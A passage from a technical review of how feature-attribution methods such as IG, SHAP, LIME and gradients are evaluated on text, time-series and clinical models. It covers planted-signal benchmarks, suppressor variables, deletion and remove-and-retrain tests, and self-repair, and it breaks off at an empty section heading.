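The number of steps matters much less. With logits, going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed precision by at most 0.02. With probabilities and the mask baseline, the same increase raised precision for the token in context from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB.

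IG with the baseline of zeros has the same precision as Gradient × Input in all nine BERT tests, for both logits and probabilities. A likely reason is a normalisation step before BERT's first layer, which subtracts the mean of each token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. Halving a vector before this step therefore has no effect. If IG runs on the vectors that enter the step, the output stays constant along the line from the input to the baseline and jumps only at the baseline. Both methods then give every token a score close to zero, and the ranking depends largely on rounding error. The attributions would add up to almost nothing, so the completeness check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend should reveal the problem.

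The same normalisation step can also explain why averaging the entries of the gradient, instead of taking its length, gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT. Normalisation removes any constant added to every entry of a vector, so the entries of the gradient must average to zero.

### Planted signals in time series

In sensor data, a method has to identify both the moment and the channel that matter. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 synthetic datasets to test this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each sample was a grid of 50 channels by 50 time steps filled with random background values. In most datasets, they added 1 to every reading in a chosen region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The region could be a fixed box, a box that moved between samples, a few time steps across most channels, or a few channels across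 most time steps. In the rest, the class depended on the region's position.

They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over its inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results for models with accuracy above 95%. They compared ten methods, including IG, GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP, ablation and Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values by adding inputs in random orders.

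The architecture affected the results more than the method did. On the LSTM, masking the readings that a method ranked highest lowered accuracy about as fast as masking random ones. Across models, the methods identified the informative time steps much better than the informative channels. At an informative time step, nearly every channel received a high score, so recall for channels was very high and precision very low. On the convolutional network with the fixed box, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.33 for the gradient and 0.34 for DeepSHAP. With the moving box, the values were 0.23 and 0.29.

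Scores that spread over all channels at an important moment are a problem for ranking input categories, because the categories in sensor data are often channels. Summing these scores over time makes the channels look more similar in importance than they are to the model.

The weakness depends on how the model processes the data. The scores separated the informative channels from the rest when a convolutional network treated the grid as an image, and also when the temporal network received all the channels joined into one long channel. Ismail and colleagues could not explain the effect mathematically, but they proposed a remedy called temporal saliency rescaling. It masks one time step at a time and measures the total change in the scores. For the steps with the largest changes, it then masks each channel in turn, and the final score is the product of the two changes. Applied to the gradient,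 this raised the area from 0.33 to 0.40 for the fixed box and from 0.23 to 0.34 for the moving one. The gain does not seem to be general. On other synthetic series with recurrent and convolutional models, *XTSC-Bench* (2023) found that methods ranked the relevant readings slightly better without the rescaling.

### Does the model use the whole signal?

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object that Ismail and colleagues' test assumes the model uses all of the planted region and nothing outside it. A model can detect a shift of 1 from part of a large region, so a method that highlights only that part may be right. They also object that detecting a constant shift does not require the model to learn anything about order in time.

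*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes a dataset modelled on an earlier one that requires a model to combine two signals that vary over time. Slow waves fill 500 time steps, and two faster bursts of 100 steps each occur at random places. The class depends on whether the frequencies of the two bursts add up to more than 60, so a model usually has to measure both.

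Turbé and colleagues replace the highest-ranked time steps with noise and record how much the predicted probability falls. Their scores do not use the locations of the signals, although these are known. They also replace random blocks with noise during training, up to 80% of each series, so that the altered series are not off-distribution. The table gives the area under the resulting curve on their synthetic data, where higher is better.

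| Method | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| IG | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

Shapley value sampling is best or joint best on all three models, while KernelSHAP is close to random. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the gap is probably due to sampling error, because KernelSHAP has to fit one coefficient for every reading in a long series. A poor result for "SHAP" on a long sequence may therefore reflect too few samples rather than a fault in Shapley values.

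The order of the scores was more reliable than their sizes. For every method, the altered time steps' share of the total score did not match the share of the prediction lost when they were altered. Turbé and colleagues conclude that a time step with a score of 0.1 does not necessarily account for 10% of a prediction of 1, though it probably matters more than one with a score of 0.05.

In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) measured overlap with the planted signal on four synthetic datasets, one based on the sum of two frequencies, and included attention among the methods they tested. Scores from a transformer's attention weights had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.08 to 0.35, almost the same as random scores. When they weighted the attention by gradients in the same transformer, the area rose to between 0.54 and 0.67. This agrees with Eggen and colleagues'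 finding on text that gradient weighting makes attention more useful for ranking inputs.

DeepSHAP scored 0.54 to 0.61 in that test, IG 0.36 to 0.73 and KernelSHAP 0.12 to 0.37. Pandey and colleagues computed these scores on a convolutional network, so differences from the attention scores may come from the model as well as the method. Their own classifier, which has a built-in scoring method, scored highest, at 0.94 to 0.99. But overlap is highest when a method marks the whole window. A few cycles may be enough to measure a burst's frequency, so a method could score lower for correctly showing that the model used only part of the window.

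### Sequences with nothing to find

The right answer is also known in advance when no token is informative. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops. A second contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer transformer, ten times on each dataset. As expected, the models classified no better than chance.

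For each of 1,000 test sequences per dataset, they recorded the position and type of the token that each method ranked first. If neither the method nor the model has a preference, every position and every type should come first equally often. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between the results and this even distribution, averaged over the three datasets. The distance here runs from 0, for no preference, to 1.

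| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| IG | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| IG × Input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that switches groups of tokens on and off together. The gradient has the strongest bias in every column. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it gives much more weight to the start of the sequence, while IG weights positions more evenly but gives more weight to full stops than to commas. On average, position bias is weaker for ModernBERT than for BERT, but token-type bias is stronger.

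The gradient was also the best method for finding shortcuts in BERT. The two results are compatible because a strong cue can outweigh a bias toward certain positions. This bias matters more when the evidence in a text is weak or spread over many words.

Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences mainly to the methods, since different methods show different preferences on the same model. But the output of a model trained on random labels may still depend more on the first token than on the tenth. The preferences also varied between training runs, with an average distance between runs of 0.26 for position preferences on BERT. The explanation method was the same each time, so part of the pattern must come from the model.

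They also report that the method with the strongest position preference always differed most from the others, and take this as a sign that outliers are less trustworthy. The pattern is partly a result of arithmetic, because if most methods are close to uniform, a method that is far from uniform will also be far from them.

A second experiment used real sentences. Each text joined three sentences that all expressed a causal relation, or three that did not. Every triple appeared in all six orders, so the top word of a method without a position preference should fall equally often in the first, second and third sentence. The models classified these texts almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98. On BERT, the top word was in the last sentence slightly too often, especially in texts without a causal relation. Position preferences were weaker overall on ModernBERT, though Partition SHAP still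 had a distance of 0.11 on the causal texts, compared with 0.01 for LIME.

### Suppressor variables

Tests with planted signals count a score as correct if it falls on inputs that carry information about the class. A model can have good reason to use inputs that carry none. Suppose one sensor records a patient's movement plus the vibration of the bed, $x_1=y+d$, and a second sensor records only the vibration, $x_2=d$. The class depends on the movement $y$, which is independent of the vibration $d$. The model

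$$f=x_1-x_2$$

recovers $y$ exactly. The second sensor is a suppressor variable. Its readings are unrelated to the class, but the model needs them to cancel the noise in the first sensor.

If $y=1$ and $d=2$, then $x_1=3$ and $x_2=2$. The model is additive, so with a baseline of zero, SHAP, IG and leave-one-out all give scores of 3 and −2. These scores describe the model correctly, because without the second sensor its output would be 3 instead of 1. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the −2 that vibration is evidence against the class. In a test in which only $x_1$ counts as the right answer, the −2 would be an error by all three methods.

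The conditional version of SHAP reduces the suppressor's score, but not to zero. If $y$ and $d$ are independent standard normal variables, the expected output is 0 when nothing is known, 1.5 when only $x_1=3$ is known, 0 when only $x_2=2$ is known, and 1 when both are known. The scores are therefore 1.25 for $x_1$ and −0.25 for $x_2$. The suppressor $x_2$ still gets a nonzero score because knowing the vibration changes the estimate of movement based on the first reading.

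Ablation therefore tests whether a model uses an input, which is a separate question from whether that input is related to the outcome. The correlation between $x_2$ and the class measures that relationship. SHAP, IG and ablation all show that $x_2$ matters to the model, but this is no evidence that vibration would be worth studying as a sign of the patient's condition.

Suppressors can also occur in benchmarks by accident. In some of Ismail and colleagues' datasets, the background is autoregressive, with each reading equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus noise of variance 1. Each background reading therefore has a variance of $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3. A model can reduce the noise in the planted box's first reading to a variance of 1 by subtracting 0.9 times the reading just before it. That earlier reading is outside the box and carries no information about the class, so the benchmark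 would penalise a method for correctly giving it a high score.

### How much a planted cue settles

Planting a cue can also accidentally create a second one. In *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such data, Baer (2026) warns that classes may end up with different overall statistics, which the model can use instead of the intended signal. Suppose one class contains a pulse that raises the average of the series and the other contains an oscillation that does not. If the researcher rescales every series to an average of zero, the background will be lower in the first class than in the second. A model could classify perfectly from the background, and any method that revealed this would score worse on the benchmark.

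Even when the model uses the cue, it may also use other tokens. Suppose a shortcut token adds 6 to the logit of the correct class, and the words of the review add or subtract 2. The model then always follows the shortcut, but the other words still affect its output. When they add 2, a correct explanation puts only 6/8 of the total score on the shortcut token. One of the measures in Baer's package, the share of the total score that falls on the planted signal, would be wrongly lower for this explanation than for one that put 100% there. Bastings and colleagues' precision avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the shortcut's tokens rank highest.

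Planted shortcuts are also simpler than most natural cues. Each of Bastings and colleagues' shortcuts occurs once per text and always determines the label. A clinical record may contain a diagnosis, a prescription and several laboratory results that all suggest the same disease, with none of them decisive. A method that ranks a single decisive token first may still rank such overlapping evidence badly, as leave-one-out can.

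Bastings and colleagues recommend planting the type of shortcut a developer suspects and choosing the method that detects it best. Their results come from a single training run per model, and the difference between the LSTM and BERT suggests that developers should repeat the test on their own architecture. The test can help them choose a method, but it cannot confirm that the method's ranking is correct for the model they want to explain, because the model with the planted shortcut is a different one.

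## What ablation tests can and cannot confirm

Unlike tests with a planted cue, ablation can examine the model already in use. Researchers use it to produce explanatory scores, such as leave-one-out, and to test the rankings that other methods produce. The test assumes that if a ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked tokens should change the output most. The earlier comparison of gradient-weighted attention with SHAP on BERT was a test of this kind.

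A leave-one-out score measures exactly how much the model's output changes when a token is removed. That difference does not prove that the model normally relies on the token, or that a ranking with large differences at the top is faithful.

### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A deletion curve shows the class score as tokens disappear one after another, from the top of a ranking down. With a good ranking the curve falls early, so the area under it is small. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency summarise the same idea at a few fixed points. If $T_k$ is the set of tokens in the top $k$ percent of the ranking, $c$ is the predicted class and $K$ is a list of percentages, then

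$$\mathrm{Comp}=\frac1{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus T_k})\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Suff}=\frac1{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[f_c(x)-f_c(x_{T_k})\bigr],$$

where $x_{\setminus T_k}$ is the input without those tokens and $x_{T_k}$ is the input with only those tokens. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% for both. High comprehensiveness is good and so is low sufficiency. Sufficiency can be negative, which means that the model is more confident with the selected tokens alone than with the whole text.

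An example record contains two high glucose readings, an insulin order and a sodium result. The predicted risk is 0.10 for an empty record. One glucose reading adds 0.50, and the second adds nothing more. Insulin adds 0.18 and sodium adds 0.02, so the full record's risk is 0.80. Leave-one-out assigns 0 to each glucose reading, 0.18 to insulin and 0.02 to sodium. SHAP assigns 0.25 to each glucose reading and the same scores as leave-one-out to insulin and sodium. The table shows comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top one and top two tokens in each ranking.

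| | Leave-one-out ranking | SHAP ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Order of removal | Insulin, sodium, glucose, glucose | Glucose, glucose, insulin, sodium |
| Risk after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | 0.80, 0.62, 0.60, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.30, 0.12, 0.10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Drop when the top one or two go | 0.18, 0.20 | 0, 0.50 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Drop when only the top one or two stay | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.20 |
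| Sufficiency | 0.51 | 0.20 |

SHAP does better on all three summary measures, but leave-one-out does better when only one token is removed. No ranking of this record's tokens is best on every measure. Removing the two glucose readings lowers the risk by 0.50, more than removing any other pair. The best pair to keep is one glucose reading and the insulin order, which alone give a risk of 0.78. A method can therefore do well on comprehensiveness and poorly on sufficiency without being wrong. Fan and colleagues ranked their methods by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, which hides such differences.

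### Methods that resemble the test

Leave-one-out always does best on a one-token deletion test that uses the same replacement value, class and output scale, because it ranks tokens by the same drop that the test measures. This follows from the definitions, so the result does not show whether leave-one-out is more faithful than SHAP or IG.

With larger sets of tokens, a method can still optimize the test scores directly. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a beam search that builds an ordering of the tokens step by step, keeping only the few partial orderings that score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Even when the search kept only one partial ordering at each step, it beat LIME on those measures and was more than ten times faster. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts the two measures as the definition of a good explanation may as well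 use the search.

Hase and colleagues tested random search, which tries random sets of tokens and keeps the set with the best score. When given the same number of passes through the model as LIME, typically 1,000, it had better sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points on a scale of 100. Only a more directed search of their own consistently outperformed it. These searches find the tokens whose removal or retention changes the output most. This is useful if the user wants to know about that change, but comprehensiveness is then no longer independent evidence for the explanation.

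A method also tends to score better when it uses the same replacement value as the test. As the example of $2a+b$ showed, a baseline of zero and a baseline near the average can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. A test that replaces inputs with zeros will favour the first ranking, and one that uses averages will favour the second. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, LIME and the search methods hid tokens from the transformer's attention, while IG used a baseline of mask tokens. On natural language inference with standard BERT models, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 82 and IG had 34. Some of that gap may be because LIME more closely resembles the test. IG also ran on probabilities, the setting that made it worse at finding planted shortcuts.

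### Drops caused by unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on complete records may behave oddly when half the entries are masked. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on images by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

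Hooker and colleagues conclude that, without retraining, one cannot tell whether a drop comes from lost information or from the strange input. Hase and colleagues object that the cause is clear for one fixed model, because the analyst replaced some inputs and the prediction changed. They think the problem is how people interpret the drop. Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words by sentiment. Replacing the word always leaves a lone mask token, which never occurs in training. The model's prediction for that token depends largely on the random starting parameters and other arbitrary settings, and every leave-one-out score subtracts this prediction from the original one. The subtraction is correct, but the score would mislead a reader who expects it to reflect what the model learned from data. This version of the criticism is more precise because it separates the effect of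 the replacement from the model's ordinary reliance on the word.

Unfamiliar inputs can also hide a drop in confidence that ought to occur. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. In natural language inference, they shortened only the second of the two sentences. It shrank to 1.5 words on average, but the models remained nearly as confident as before. One model judged with a confidence of 0.98 that "Two man is dancing on the street" contradicted a sentence about a man and a woman dancing. With only "dancing" left, its confidence in a contradiction was 0.71. For pairs where the first sentence implies the second, human accuracy fell from 76% on full sentences to 28% on the shortened ones.

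Those leftover words have good sufficiency scores, although people find them meaningless. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since models are not trained to give low confidence on fragments. Some of the words may also be real shortcuts that the model learned, and sufficiency alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The importance of the remaining words was also unstable. In one question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

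How an analyst removes tokens affects how strongly the model reacts. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar transformer, in five ways:

- hiding them from attention;
- replacing them with the mask token;
- deleting them;
- setting their embeddings to zero;
- averaging the predictions over likely words from a language model.

Hiding and masking lowered accuracy least. On film reviews with BERT, zero embeddings lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Filling the gaps with likely words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. Accuracy may be an imperfect measure of strangeness here, because a plausible substitute word can be evidence for the wrong class.

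### When removal changes nothing

Removing an important token may have no effect because another token carries the same information, as with the two glucose readings. The network can also compensate internally, which researchers call self-repair.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe how this happens in an attention head. Suppose the head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If an experimenter suppresses the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the experimenter suppresses both. The gradient misses the effect as well. For an attention score $a_j$ (the number that the softmax turns into the weight $s_j$),

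$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k),$$

where $z$ is the model's output and $g_k$ is the rate at which it changes with the weight $s_k$. If the heavily weighted positions all have the same $g$, the gradient is close to zero for each of them, however much they matter together. Edin and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and stopping either one would not have saved him.

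They found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the language model and dataset. Suppressing the two largest attention scores together had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone. They had selected cases in which the values of $g$ were nearly equal, so small individual effects were to be expected. The experiment confirms the mechanism but does not measure how often it hides an important word.

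Layer normalisation is another source of self-repair. It rescales the sum of many contributions to a standard size, so removing one contribution enlarges the rest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies it as one of several mechanisms that compensate when attention heads are removed, across different models and varied text.

For ranking input tokens, correcting for normalisation seems to matter more than correcting for the softmax. Edin and colleagues built a gradient method, GIM, that does both, and tested its token rankings by comprehensiveness. On yes/no questions with a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, GIM scored 0.69 with both corrections, 0.68 without the softmax correction and 0.36 without the normalisation correction.

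The self-repair experiments altered attention scores or whole heads, so they do not show how often deleting a word or a clinical entry triggers compensation. But because compensation is possible, an unchanged output shows only that the model can reach the same answer without the deleted token, which may still have contributed to the original computation.

### Replacement values and the order of categories

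Deletion, masking, averaging and shuffling remove different information. Suppose a hospital model treats a large number of laboratory results as a sign of severe illness but ignores their values. Deleting the results removes the count, so laboratory results look important. Replacing each value with the average, or with a value from another patient, keeps the count and does not change the prediction. Masking may also keep the count, if the model can still count the masked entries. Shuffling the entries within a record tests only whether the model uses their order. The choice of method alone could therefore determine whether laboratory results rank above or below another category, such as heart rate.

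In *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021) trained a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, to estimate blood pressure from an electrocardiogram (ECG) and an optical pulse signal from the fingertip. The output is a continuous signal rather than a class, but ablation works the same way. The average error on validation data was 14.90. Replacing the ECG with zeros raised it to 17.42, and replacing the pulse signal with zeros raised it to 17.32. Using average values instead of zeros reversed the order, with errors of 16.97 for the ECG and 18.05 for the pulse signal.

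The two results with zeros are almost equal, and on the test set the pulse signal ranked first with either replacement. Resta and colleagues call the choice of replacement secondary, which is reasonable for this model. The length of the replaced stretch may matter as much. On the test set, replacing 25 time steps with zeros changed the GRU's output more for the ECG (0.62) than for the pulse (0.52), while replacing 125 steps changed it more for the pulse (1.54) than for the ECG (1.43). The reported ranges overlap in both cases.

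Their results also show why loss of accuracy is a poor measure of reliance. In a GRU with added convolutional layers, replacing the pulse signal with zeros lowered the validation error from 14.81 to 14.52. The error could not have changed unless the output did, so the model does use the pulse signal, even though its estimates were slightly better without it. The change in output is therefore a better measure of what a model uses, while the change in error shows what helps it.

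### Retraining without the removed inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), a form of ablation with retraining, to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They scored the pixels of every training and test image with one method, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times per setting. Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should lower the new networks' accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

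On three image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients or IG lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Two methods that compute gradients over noisy copies of the image, and then square them or take their variance, did far better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on smaller images, where accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by DeepSHAP or IG.

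Part of the reason may be that neighbouring pixels are redundant. If a method removes scattered pixels, a new network can learn to fill in the gaps, but it cannot recover a whole region so easily. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that smoothing a method's scores improved its result, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a persistent bias towards blurry maps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

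Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and tried to reduce the effect of redundancy. If "great" is masked in "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a new model can still infer the sentiment from "liked". Their recursive version masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model, uses it to score the remaining tokens, and repeats. A method that gave "liked" a low score in the first round can give it a high score in the second.

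They applied it to an LSTM with attention and to RoBERTa. The score in the table is the area between the method's performance curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the largest possible area. Random masking scores 0, and a method that removed all useful information at once would score 100.

| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, IG | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, IG |
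|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes notes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Anaemia notes | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |

No method is best in every case. IG leads on film reviews and attention leads on diabetes notes. On SNLI, IG is worse than random for the LSTM but better than attention for RoBERTa. Some figures are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for attention on anaemia notes runs from about 1 to 15. The team left out SHAP because scoring every text at every step would take too long.

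Using such scores to choose which words to mask can also reveal the label. If a method removes "bad" from every negative review, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and the new model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues note that such leakage raises the new model's performance, so it can only make a method look worse than it is.

### Information in the data and use by the model

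Retraining tests a different model from the one that produced the scores. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture on a task rather than a single trained model. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that retraining mainly shows whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

An artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues shows the difference, though they interpret it another way. It has 16 features, four of which contain a weak signal $z$ that determines the class. All 16 contain a much stronger shared noise $\eta$:

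$$\mathbf x=\frac{\mathbf a z}{10}+\mathbf d\,\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},$$

where $\mathbf a$ is zero for the 12 uninformative features. They trained a linear model and then removed those 12 features first, supposedly the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until the informative features began to go. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly approved a bad ranking.

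But the linear model does use the 12 features. If the small noise $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is independent across features, the least-squares weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf a-\mathbf d\,\frac{\mathbf d\cdot\mathbf a}{\mathbf d\cdot\mathbf d+0.01},$$

which is generally nonzero even where $\mathbf a$ is zero. The 12 features are suppressors, like the bed-vibration sensor described earlier, and the model subtracts them to cancel $\eta$. Removing them damages this model because it relied on them. The retrained model does well because the four informative features are enough to cancel the noise among themselves. Both tests are right about different questions: what the first model used, and what information a new model needs.

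If accuracy still shows a clear and repeatable drop after retraining without a category, this suggests that the first model used that category. Had the first model not used it, the same accuracy would be achievable without it, and a new model with the same architecture and training should come close. If accuracy recovers after retraining, the first model may still have used the category, because the new model may have switched to a substitute.

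### An illustrative case

Suppose a hospital classifier has an accuracy of 0.85, which falls to 0.62 when an analyst masks all diagnosis codes. A new model trained without diagnosis codes reaches 0.84.

The score of 0.84 shows that other entries can replace almost everything the codes contribute to accuracy. For instance, the new model may infer from an insulin prescription that a patient has diabetes, even though the first model could have relied on the diagnosis code. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 may just be variation between training runs.

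The first model's accuracy is only 0.62 on records with masked diagnoses, either because it relied on the codes or because the masks themselves disrupted its predictions. The analyst can test this by masking the same number of randomly chosen entries from other categories. If accuracy stays at 0.81, disruption from the masks probably explains little of the drop, but if accuracy falls to 0.64, it could explain most of it. She can also avoid masks by replacing each patient's codes with another patient's. Accuracy near 0.62 would then point to reliance on the codes, though wrong codes can cause errors beyond those caused by losing the right ones.

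How she removed the codes for retraining also matters. Deleting the entries is safer here than masking them, because a model retrained on masked codes could still count the diagnoses, and their number may predict the outcome.

Both figures have practical uses. If the hospital stopped recording diagnoses and kept the old model, with masks in place of the codes, it should expect an accuracy of about 0.62. If it trained a new model without the codes, it could expect about 0.84.

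### Training with masks

The most direct way to make ablated inputs familiar to a model is to include them in training. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with most of its tokens hidden at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on ablated texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods.

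On yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness that random search achieved fell from 55.8 for the standard models to 31.6 for those trained with gaps. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs caused much of the standard models' drop in confidence when words were removed, although a model trained with gaps may also learn to make better use of redundant words.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, masking between 0% and 100% of the tokens in half of each batch. They used a statistical test to check whether the model's internal activations on ablated texts looked like those on masked validation texts. Of the nine explanation methods they compared, those that mask tokens to compute their scores became consistently more faithful and generally did better than gradient methods. They also measured faithfulness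 by masking tokens, so part of this advantage comes from the similarity between these methods and the faithfulness measure, which mask training does not remove.

Mask training changes what ablation measures. The model learns to predict the class from whatever tokens remain, so its scores move towards those of the conditional rule for SHAP, and removing a token whose information is available elsewhere will change them little. Random masks may also fail to prepare a model for records in which every diagnosis is missing, so developers planning group ablation should mask whole categories in training. The results describe only the model trained this way, so they cannot validate explanations of a standard classifier already in use.

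The approach is feasible for large models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to reconstruct masked text, so it learned a representation of a missing token. Its benchmark scores were within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

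Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be uncertain about the meaningless fragments, which barely changed accuracy on ordinary inputs. The remedy was partial, since the average fragment that preserved the answer grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 for questions about a paragraph but only from 1.5 to 2.2 for natural language inference.

### Groups, controls and several replacements

Ablating inputs together detects what single removals miss. For two tokens or categories $a$ and $b$, the useful quantity is

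$$\Delta_{ab}-\Delta_a-\Delta_b,$$

the joint drop minus the two separate drops. For the two glucose readings it is $0.50-0-0=0.50$, and a positive value like this suggests that one input can stand in for the other. A negative value suggests that the model needs both. If three entries duplicate one another, removing any two still changes nothing, so even a complete set of pairs can miss redundancy. Testing every combination is practical for a handful of categories, but a record of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs alone.

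The formula requires signed changes, but Resta and colleagues report average absolute changes. For 125-step gaps, the GRU's output changed by 1.43 without the ECG, 1.54 without the pulse signal and 2.51 without both. The joint change is smaller than the sum of the separate changes, 2.97, but this can happen even in an additive model if one signal pushes the output up where the other pushes it down, so that their effects partly cancel. The smaller joint change is therefore not evidence that the model needs both signals.

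A random control shows how much of the drop comes from removing that many tokens of any kind. Hooker et al., Madsen et al. and Fan et al. all compared their methods with random rankings. In Fan et al.'s clinical tests, three of the six methods did worse than the random ranking on some combinations of model and task. When the test removes a category, the control should repeatedly remove the same number of tokens from other categories. These tokens should be spread through the record the way the category's tokens are, because removing 50 scattered entries may disturb a model less than removing 50 in a row.

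It also helps to repeat the test with several replacement values, such as masks, averages and values from other patients. If the order of the categories stays the same, that order is less likely to be a product of one replacement value. If the order changes, the analyst should report each order with its replacement value, since averaging the orders would hide the disagreement.

The table applies when the analyst has measured the change in the model's output, or in accuracy for entries that involve retraining, and has repeated the test often enough to rule out random variation.

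| Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop when one input or category goes | The prediction depends on that input when the rest stays in place and this replacement stands for "absent" | That the model uses the input as people would, that the input causes the outcome, or, without a matched control, that lost information explains the drop |
| No drop | The model can give the same output without the input | That the model ignored the input, or that the input contains no information about the class |
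| Drop only when several inputs go together | The inputs can stand in for one another, or the network compensates for the loss of any one | A ranking of the inputs within the group |
| Recovery after retraining | The remaining data contain enough information for a new model to do as well | That the first model did not rely on the removed input |
| Drop that remains after retraining | The removed input contains information that this kind of model cannot get elsewhere, and the first model probably used it | How much the first model relied on it for any single prediction |

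## Comparisons on clinical, sensor and biological sequences

Most of the evidence so far comes from text classifiers and artificial sequences. Hospital records, sensor readings and biological sequences bring further difficulties. Entries can arrive at irregular intervals, few people can tell at a glance whether a ranking of laboratory results or DNA letters looks sensible, and users often want to rank whole variables or sensors. Studies in these fields also tend to compare methods by their scores on an ablation test. These scores show which ranking does best on the test, but not how similar the rankings are.

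### Ablation scores on hospital records

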